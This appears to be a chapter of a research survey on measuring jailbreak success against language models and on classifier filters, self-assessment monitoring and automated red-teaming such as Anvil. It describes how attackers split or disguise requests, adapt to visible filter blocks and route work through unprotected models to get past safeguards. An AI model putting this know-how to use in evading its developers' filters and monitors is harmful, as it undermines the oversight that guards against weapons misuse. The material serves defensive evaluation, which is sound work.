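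A curve of success rate against budget is more useful than a rate at one budget, because it shows both the success rate for a given budget and the budget needed for a given success rate. For example, combining Best-of-N with another published technique reduced the tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. Comparing the attacks only at 10,000 tries would not show this reduction. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend such curves, because a model that rarely fails on one try may still fail under repetition.

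Reporting success rates at several budgets takes little extra work, because a tester who records when each success occurs in a 1,000-try run already has the results for every smaller budget. This works best when tries are independent. An attack that explores early and specialises later, as Red-TTT does, might search differently if it had only 50 tries, so its first 50 tries in a longer run could understate what it can do with that budget.

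### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. For example, two-year survival on one drug can't be fairly compared with three-year survival on another, however large the trials. The second, measurement validity, requires that each test measure its quantity accurately.

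One published comparison is incoherent because it gave one attack many more attempts than the other. It reported success rates on Llama 2 (13B) of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each request and kept the highest-scoring one, while GCG got a single reply. If each reply had only a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would still include at least one success 98% of the time. Researchers have suggested that a fairer test would also have tried 392 of the suffixes GCG produced during its search.

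Any attack that gets many tries should be compared with a baseline that repeats the plain request equally often. One study compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 tries, against plain requests sent once. On Llama 2 (7B), the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, the best jailbreak 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sent the same plain requests 50 times with highly random sampling, and the success rate was 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from asking more often.

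Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary setting. Llama 2 complied with none of 50 plain requests when asked once. When each request was repeated 100 times, a language-model judge using StrongREJECT's criteria found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while one of the researchers, reading informally, estimated about 42%. Keyword matching gave 100%, partly because it counted some incoherent replies as successes. Hughes and colleagues did include a repetition baseline, and Best-of-N clearly beat it.

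An attack success rate can be invalid because of the requests as well as the judge. The 17-jailbreak study used 160 "harmful" requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not in two. A model that answers requests that don't break the policy can get a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong. A judge can also make two equally vulnerable models look different if its errors differ between them. Even with 80% accuracy on both, it could report a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

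### How much a sample can show

If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%. This comes from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of behaviours and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose attack A succeeds on 30 behaviours and attack B on 40 of the same 100. From the totals alone, the 95% confidence interval for B's advantage is about −3 to +23 points. The tester can narrow this by checking which behaviours each attack succeeded on. If 15 behaviours were broken only by B and 5 only by A, the interval is about 1.5 to 18.5 points, and B is probably better. Publishing results for each behaviour lets other researchers make this comparison.

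When no attack succeeds, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be about 1%. If all 300 targeted one behaviour, an attacker with 100 attempts could still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance, a tester would need about 28,000 attempts without a success.

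More tries can't make up for too few behaviours. Suppose a tester makes 100 tries at each of 100 behaviours, and the attack succeeds every time on one behaviour but never on the rest. The tester has seen one vulnerable behaviour in 100, so the interval for the share of vulnerable behaviours is 0.2% to 5.4%. Treating the 10,000 tries as independent also gives a rate of 1%, but the interval is too narrow, at 0.8% to 1.2%.

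Published error bars often cover only one source of uncertainty. Hughes and colleagues calculated theirs by reshuffling the recorded attempts on the same 159 behaviours, so they reflect chance in the search but not in the choice of behaviours. Nguyen and colleagues ran their full experiment once and claim no statistical significance. Their 50-point gap is too large to come from chance in choosing 50 behaviours, but a single run can't show how much it would change if they repeated the attacks. Error bars also can't correct for a list of behaviours that differs from what real attackers want.

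### Shared benchmarks and their successors

HarmBench used shared behaviours and a shared judge, and it also fixed the length of the target's replies because measured success fell as replies grew longer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* suggests that the judge caused this, since adding words to the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless. JailbreakBench, another benchmark from 2024, went further by distinguishing white-box attacks, black-box attacks and attacks transferred from another model.

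These benchmarks made results easier to compare, but not every developer used them. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models as of March 2024. To fill some of the gaps, they ran HarmBench and four other benchmarks on 24 prominent models.

Stronger attacks then made the scores less informative. In the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, PRS succeeded on at least 94% of behaviours for eight of the ten models, and REPRO later reached 100% on all 36 of its targets. A benchmark can't rank models when they all fail almost completely. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because developers can train on published requests and attacks. R2D2, for instance, resisted the attack it was trained against but not a modified version of it.

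HarmBench also tests single messages. Single-message and multi-turn tests can't replace each other. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, reports that their success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite.

By 2026 several organisations had introduced alternatives, including the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLCommons says the benchmark builds on an ordinary safety test by grading a system's replies to hazardous requests, then applying publicly known attacks and grading the new replies. The difference between the two grades is the system's Resilience Gap. MLCommons reports that all 39 models in an early test did worse under attack. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* did not name the systems, so buyers could not use it to choose between them. Maple and colleagues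 describe version 1.0, which followed in 2026.

The gap between a system's scores with and without an attack excludes failures that happen without one, but it should be reported with the original scores. A system that drops from 60% safe replies to 55% under attack has a smaller gap than one that drops from 99% to 90%, yet it is far less safe. Because the attacks are public, a small gap may also be partly due to training against them.

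The security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, though that also prevents outsiders from checking whether the requests are really harmful. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a safeguard breaks in a single attempt, with results for 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. On the chemical test, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. These rates don't show how often an attacker would succeed with repeated attempts. If repeated attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate of 1.4% could mean a success rate anywhere from 1.4% to 76% after 100 attempts.

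Attack success rates don't account for how useful a model is or how serious each jailbreak is, but some other measures do. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presents an index that combines four public evaluations with a new adversarial test. The index also counts whether a model answers harmless requests, because a model can resist every attack by refusing everything. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to rate each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and its ease of use. A technique that elicits rude jokes would then not count the same as one that elicits weapon designs.

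### Why image attacks were easier to measure

Attacks on image classifiers were simpler to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why researchers could limit changes to an image but not changes to a prompt. The correct label depends on the image, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, whereas a forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the prompt was.

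Whether an attack on a language model succeeded depends on a judge's opinion of whether the reply is harmful, while an image classifier's errors can be counted without a judge. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful replies that the judge misses. Companies also change their models and filters without notice, so a second researcher may not be testing the same system as the first.

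Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that small changes to images were always an artificial problem, so the new difficulty may come from finally studying realistic attackers. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They reply that this shows progress on average cases, while most models still fail against determined attackers. They also wrote that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst attacks. Automated attackers have since improved, which weakens that part of the argument, but better attackers do not determine what counts as harm or stop commercial systems from changing.

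They recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, well-defined problems, even if these leave out some realistic attacks. The threat model of Boreiko and colleagues is one attempt to define such a problem, with a single message, a fixed filter and measured computation. Results obtained under the same rules can be compared, but they don't show what an attacker could do outside those rules.

### What a result has to state

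*Comparison requires valid measurement* and Nguyen and colleagues make overlapping recommendations for reporting. Together with the points above, they suggest that a comparable result has to state:

- **Behaviours:** which requests the tester used, how the tester chose them, and why answering them would be harmful.
- **Target:** the model version, the date, the settings for randomness and reply length, and any filters.
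- **Attacker:** what access the attacker had, and whether the attack was adapted to this target.
- **Success:** the criterion, the judge, and the judge's error rates for each attack and target.
- **Unit:** whether the rate counts attempts, behaviours within k tries, or behaviours on which one fixed technique works.
- **Budget:** queries, computation, time and money, including the work of helper models, with the stopping rule and a curve of success against budget.
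- **Baseline:** how often the plain request succeeds with the same number of tries.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of behaviours, a confidence interval, and the variation between complete runs.

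## How classifier filters change attack success

An attack on a model with classifier filters has to get past the filters as well as the model's refusal training, so it usually succeeds less often than it would against the model alone. Filters also block some harmless requests, and a developer can usually stop more attacks only by blocking more of these requests.

### Where filters sit

A filter can examine a conversation at several points, and the attacks it misses depend partly on what it can see there.

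| Position | What the filter examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message, before the model replies | A disguised request may look harmless until the model answers it |
| Output | The reply, often while the model is writing it | A disguised reply may look harmless without the request |
| Whole exchange | The reply together with the request | It costs more, because a capable filter has to run throughout the reply |
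| Probe | The model's internal activity as it writes | It is a very simple calculation, so it may miss subtle cases |
| Review after the fact | Finished conversations, sometimes many from one account | The user already has the reply |

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, write the common arrangement of one input filter and one output filter as a rule. If q is the user's message and r is the model's reply, the user receives r only if

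f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(r) < t_r

Here f_q and f_r are the two filters' scores, each between 0 and 1, and t_q and t_r are thresholds that the developer chooses. If either score is too high, the user gets an empty reply or a refusal.

An output filter can score text in batches as the model writes and stop the model partway through its reply. A developer can also respond to a flag without refusing. For example, when the filters on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, Anthropic can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

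### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. In an invented example, a filter receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 (0.01%) |
| 0.7 | 95 | 5 | 5,000 (0.05%) |
| 0.5 | 99 | 1 | 50,000 (0.5%) |

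Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 blocks about 267 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. Lowering it further to 0.5 blocks 11,250 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. A developer who considers a missed attack 1,000 times as bad as a blocked harmless request should choose 0.7. If the filter covers biological weapons, the developer may well think a miss is more than 11,250 times as bad, and choose 0.5.

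Anthropic blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 out of caution and calls these requests a "safety margin". Cybersecurity needs this margin because a company looking for weaknesses in its own software may send the same request as a criminal looking for a way in. Anthropic tries to block work that mainly helps attackers, along with high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as writing programs that exploit a weakness. It expects to allow many lower-risk requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

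The larger margin interfered with benchmark tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that almost every biology and cybersecurity question was refused. Vals AI published two sets of scores because the filters had made it unclear which system the benchmark was measuring. One set included Opus's answers, and the other counted each refusal as a failure.

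Anthropic has since reduced these interruptions. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, would interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session. This reduction doesn't show whether the filters also miss more attacks, which depends on whether Anthropic moved the threshold or built a filter that better separates attacks from legitimate requests.

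### Rare attacks and false alarms

The filter in the middle row of the table catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks only 0.05% of harmless ones, yet fewer than 2% of the requests it flags are harmful. Of its 5,095 flags, 95 are correct and about 5,000 are false alarms. There are about 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so even a tiny error rate on harmless requests produces more false alarms than correct flags.

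A filter's precision, the share of its flags that are real, depends on how common harmful requests are, as a judge's does:

precision = h × s / [h × s + (1 − h) × f]

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, s is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is its false positive rate. The table applies this to the same filter.

| Harmful requests per 10 million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
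|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
| 5 million | 4.75 million | 2,500 | 99.9% |

The last row resembles a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A filter with 99.9% precision on such a benchmark can have 1.9% precision in use if harmful requests are much rarer there.

The harm from low precision depends on what the developer does with a flag. If the filter only blocks the reply, one harmless request in 2,000 goes unanswered, which may be tolerable. But a developer who banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people, and reviewers would have to read about 54 flagged conversations to find one real attack. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

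According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and logging. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people had sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate red-teaming exercises had produced another 378. Staff read the remaining 62, about one for every two million chats, and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, reading flagged transcripts can't reveal attacks that the scan missed.

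### Filters trained on written rules

Training a filter takes many examples of harmful and harmless text, and real examples of people seeking help with weapons are scarce. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated the examples from a "constitution", a written list of rules for what the filters should allow and block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not recipes for mustard gas. Claude used the rules to write many harmful and harmless requests and replies. Anthropic then translated some into other languages, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained an input filter and an output filter on the results. It also included harmless requests from a contractor so that the filters would learn not to block them. If a new type of attack appears, the company can revise the rules and generate new examples.

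Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an early version of the filter, which protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were offered up to $15,000 to make the model answer ten forbidden questions with a single technique. Nobody succeeded, but this version also blocked too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

Anthropic tested a revised version of the filters on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters in place. The filters increased computation by 23.7%. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If real, a rise that small could still matter in use, because it would mean 38,000 more refusals in every 10 million conversations.

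Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got an answer to at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak.

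These conditions were easier than those a real attacker would face. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the filters and updated the filters when it found a weakness.

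### Reading the request and the reply together

Filters that check inputs and outputs separately can miss some attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic reported that attackers had evaded its filters by breaking up a harmful request or by having the model disguise its answer. Two such techniques reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, a relative loss (or "jailbreak tax") of 56% and 34%. The difference between the two concerned Anthropic because it suggested that attackers could find other techniques that reduced accuracy less.

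Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking the reply in light of the request as the model writes. Anthropic then reduced the computation needed by using two filters in sequence. In a bug bounty, people tried to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

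| System | Queries sent | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate filters, but it is based on only two jailbreaks. If the systems had been equally easy to break, a test of this size would still have found two or fewer jailbreaks about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed is further evidence that the exchange classifier was stronger. Four jailbreaks of the separate filters got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the normal detail, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours.

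The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate filters, so Anthropic tried a cascade. A first filter that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate filter that uses more. The first filter's flags don't cause refusals, so its threshold can be low enough to catch nearly every attack, even though it also flags many harmless exchanges.

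The savings are easy to work out. The cheap filter cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one, and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the expensive filter on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

and the cheap filter accounts for 77% of that. With newer models and other improvements, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier. Most of the remaining cost came from screening harmless exchanges, so the next step was to make the screening cheaper.

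For this, Anthropic used linear probes. As a model writes, each token produces a long list of internal numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

A standard function then converts z into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations.

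One odd token could produce a high z and stop a harmless reply, so the probe is trained on the average of z over several consecutive tokens. For example, if four tokens have z values of −3, −3, 5 and −3, the third alone implies a 99% probability of harm, but the average of −1 implies 27%. Training also gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the classification, so the probe can treat the opening of a reply as harmless even if the reply later becomes harmful.

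The final system uses a probe to screen every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier, because the two tended to detect different things. The full system uses over 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. That classifier used 50% more compute than the separate filters, so the final system uses about 27 times less than those filters.

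Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The company compares this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but that figure was the increase in refusals, which is not quite the same quantity. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

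That is strong evidence that the system resists the people who took part, but other attackers may succeed. No bounty participant had found such a jailbreak for the earlier two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Reviewing conversations after the reply

Filters that act immediately have to judge one exchange at a time and be accurate enough to justify blocking it. A later review can take more time and combine evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic described a cheap way to review every conversation, which it had used since June. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation it has just had (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). In an assessment the user doesn't see, Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves,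 whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation.

The method takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to add a few tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) puts the increase at less than 2%, whereas a separate model that reads the conversation again can add nearly a quarter.

At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those the classifier had marked as high priority. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they leave out any harmful conversations the stronger classifier missed. 凤凰网 reports that the method improves with model size. At the same false positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of harmful conversations and the largest caught 96%. The method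 also still worked on fraud and cyberattacks when Anthropic removed all examples of them from the training data.

A 1% false positive rate is 20 times the rate in the base-rate example. Over 10 million conversations, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms, far too many to block or read. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its staff.

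Grouping flags by account helps because misuse tends to recur. Suppose Anthropic reviews any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If errors are independent, an account with 20 harmless conversations has about a 0.1% chance of reaching three flags. An account with five harmful conversations has about a 93% chance, even though the filter catches only 78% of harmful conversations. In practice, errors are not independent, since a security researcher may trigger the same false alarm every day. 凤凰网 describes a remedy in which an administrator can list the work an account is authorised to do.

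The reviews have found misuse that Anthropic's other tools missed. According to 凤凰网, they found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the American centre for missing and exploited children. Until recently, reviews that combine many requests did not cover customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse spread over many of these customers' requests while the data stays in each customer's own cloud. The system has been in public testing since November 2026.

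Self-assessment did much worse when Anthropic tried it as a live filter. According to 凤凰网, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see when the filter blocked a message, so they could change the wording and try again. Attackers who get no such signal can't tell whether their message has been flagged to Anthropic's staff.

### Why fixed tests flatter a filter

A filter can do very well in a static test and badly in an adaptive one. A static test runs a fixed set of attacks against the filter, while an adaptive test lets the attacker study the filter and change the attack in response.

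One reason is that many fixed attacks were designed before the filter existed. They were meant to overcome a model's refusal training, so their designers had no reason to make the text look harmless to a separate classifier. A filter may also have learned to recognise known attacks, as R2D2 did with GCG. And a low average success rate can hide useful leads for an attacker. When Anthropic's filters reduced the success rate to 4.4%, about 440 of the 10,000 prompts still got through, and an attacker who found what these had in common would have had a good starting point.

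In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including some filters. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

An adaptive attacker learns from whatever the system reveals, so developers have an incentive to reveal little. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some safeguards that users couldn't see, explaining that visible safeguards have to be robust because attackers can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic concluded that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, because users should know which safeguards apply to them. It now tells users when it flags a request, which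 also gives attackers the kind of signal that UK AISI's automated attack relied on.

Testers should know as much as possible about the filters, because a test that depends on their ignorance stops being informative once attackers learn more. The American and British government teams that attacked Anthropic's filters received details of how the safeguards worked. One universal jailbreak they found led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

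### What another layer adds

Developers often defend imperfect filters by pointing out that an attacker has to get past several. How much a second filter helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of attacks, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, both miss 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. For cases in between,

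missed by both = m² + c × m(1 − m)

where m is the share that each filter misses and c is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With m at 10% and c at 0.5, the two filters together miss 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent errors.

The rule for combining them matters too. Here each filter also blocks 0.05% of harmless requests.

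| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, identical errors | Harmless requests blocked, independent errors | Harmless requests blocked, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 10% | 0.000025% | 0.05% |

Anthropic's cascade blocks only what both filters flag. This nearly eliminates false positives if the filters' errors are independent, but it lets through any attack that either filter misses. The cascade can work only because the screening filter has a very low threshold for flagging and so misses few attacks.

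Two filters are likely to share errors if they are similar models trained on similar examples. An attacker can also search for inputs that both filters miss. The correlation between their errors on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often both will miss an adaptive attacker's inputs.

McKenzie and colleagues tested a layered system with an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. They compared several models as filters, and many did poorly even against existing attacks. The best was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model prompted with a few examples. It beat ShieldGemma, a version of Gemma 2 that Google had trained specifically for filtering.

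With the Gemma 2 filters in place, the strongest existing attack never succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of requests whose answers could cause severe harm. McKenzie and colleagues then designed an attack for layered defences, and it succeeded on 71% of the requests. The attacker could see only the replies and which component had blocked a message. A version they developed on a different set of filters, without querying the target system, succeeded on 33%. They counted as successes only replies that a StrongREJECT judge gave its highest rating for harm.

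The old attack did better than the new one against Qwen without filters, but it never succeeded against the complete system with filters. A tester who ranked attacks on the model alone would therefore have picked the old attack.

McKenzie and colleagues also set the thresholds so strictly that each system refused 15% of harmless queries, far more than a commercial service could tolerate. At realistic thresholds, the filters would presumably have stopped even fewer attacks. But the models were small and openly available, and the best filter had not been trained specifically for filtering. The 71% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often such an attack would beat a large developer's filters. It is much better evidence that a system can have a serious weakness despite a 0% attack success rate in a static test.

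Layers are less likely to fail together if they rely on different information. A disguised request may get past every filter that checks its wording, but the disguise doesn't change who sent it or how many similar requests that account has made. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan for its ASL-3 standard, a set of stricter protections for more dangerous models, combines real-time filters with access controls, offline monitoring, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks.

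## Automated and human attackers against deployed safeguards

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a method that would match or beat all its bug bounty participants combined at getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, according to its *Previous goals*. It met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it described more fully in November under the name Anvil.

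### Anvil and the bug bounty

Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions at once. Anthropic compared it with human submissions to the jailbreak bounties it had run between April and September 2026. Anvil tried to get past each of three generations of filters that Anthropic had used in production, on the same eight questions about biological weapons, giving 24 question-filter pairs. Anthropic reports that Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other, all within 24 to 48 hours.

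The filters had been hard for people to beat. In one bounty, according to 智东西, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when both sides had sent the same number of requests, so its advantage didn't come only from sending more. In Anthropic's comparison, three universal jailbreaks from Anvil were more severe than the two best candidates from the latest bounty.

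The 24 pairs reuse eight questions and successive versions of related filters, so they are not independent tests. Still, 23 wins and no losses are unlikely to be luck. The two sides may not have had equal access, however. Anvil has tools for probing a filter's scores, whereas an outside attacker normally learns only whether the filter blocked a message. If Anvil used those tools in this comparison, some of its advantage came from better information. Anthropic also set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

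An outsider with an ordinary account could not easily copy Anvil, because Anvil needs an attacker model without safeguards. When Anthropic switched on the attacker model's own safeguards, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, most of them at the first request. Like other prompted attackers, Anvil tended to succeed more often when it used a more capable model.

### Cyberattacks with safeguards on and off

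The biology questions test whether a model gives out dangerous information. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are more demanding, because the target has to carry out a whole attack in a simulated environment without triggering its filters. In ExploitBench V8, one of the four sets of tasks, the model has to exploit 41 old vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. 智东西 reports that Anvil got a protected version of Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. ExploitBench was the hardest set, taking about 2,800 messages per task on average.

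Anthropic also ran the tests with the safeguards off, which gives a useful baseline because the tasks take some messages even without safeguards. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. The safeguards made the attacks much slower but did not prevent most of them.

Anthropic then compared Anvil with outside experts on 24 pairs of six tasks and four models. The experts tried 22 pairs and reported success on 11. But in nine of those, they had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run the attack code. Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if the protected model did every step, so at most two of the experts' successes qualified. Anvil succeeded on all 24 pairs under this rule, and its first success took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

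The strict rule makes sense for measuring what a filter prevents, since an unprotected model could have done some of the work anyway. But a criminal can use several models too, so a developer who applies only the strict rule could miss attacks in which the protected model supplies just the step the others can't do.

An older automated system at Anthropic completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118 with a similar budget. If Anthropic had tested its safeguards only with the older system, the safeguards would have appeared to stop 40% of the tasks, but they stopped 5% against Anvil.

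### Three measures of one filter

Anthropic also used Anvil to improve a filter that protects a model's hidden reasoning, which the model produces before it answers. People had also attacked this filter, sending about 2.04 million requests in total. They found their first substantial leak after about 102,200 requests and more than 27 hours, while Anvil found one after 435 requests. Within about 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks that people and Anvil found were about equally severe.

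The experts presumably used scripts, since 102,200 requests in 27 hours is about one a second. The test therefore compared people directing programs with an agent working on its own.

To compare versions of the filter quickly, Anthropic collected 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Testing with these sessions took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the versions in the same order. To measure the filter's performance, the company then replayed a fixed set of attacks, let Anvil adapt its attacks to each version of the filter, and calculated how often attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded in real traffic.

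| Measure | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks the filter missed | Not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Extraction success in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Extraction success in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

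All the measures improved. The share of fixed attacks that the filter missed fell by a factor of almost 80, but the number of requests Anvil needed only about tripled. A developer who tested only by replaying old attacks would therefore have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The real-traffic figures are the closest to what developers care about, but the hardest to interpret. Anthropic changed other defences during the same period, so it doesn't credit the whole fall to its work with Anvil. Some attackers may also have given up or moved to another service, which would change the success rate even if the filter stayed the same. The results suggest that the adaptive test correctly predicted the direction of the change, but they don't show how much real attacks will decline when Anvil needs three times as many requests.

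Repeatedly tuning a filter against the same 79 sessions could also make it do well on those sessions but worse on others. Skye and Eam saw a version of this problem when they had a coding agent retrain an open model whose refusal training had been removed. The agent could test its work on 338 questions any number of times, but refusals of harmless requests could not rise by more than five percentage points. On 337 new questions, the chosen version almost never gave harmful help, but refusals of harmless requests rose by about seven points. A developer can check for this problem by testing the filter on attack strategies kept out of tuning.

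### Why the number of queries can still rank filters

If an attacker with enough time can beat every filter, success rates will be close to 100% for all of them when many queries are allowed. The number of queries needed can still show which filter is stronger. For example, if each query independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past filter A and a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting past filter B, an attacker will need an average of 1,000 queries to get past A and 3,000 to get past B.

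| Queries | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 28% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 96% |

An attacker needs about 693 queries for an even chance of beating filter A and about 2,079 for an even chance of beating filter B, so B is three times as strong by this measure, although the two look much the same after 10,000 queries. If p is the chance of success per query, an even chance takes roughly 0.69/p queries.

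Anthropic similarly measures the number of requests by which half the sessions have succeeded. A tester can find this number even if some sessions never succeed, which would make the average impossible to calculate. The tester needs to know only that those sessions would have taken more requests than the budget allowed.

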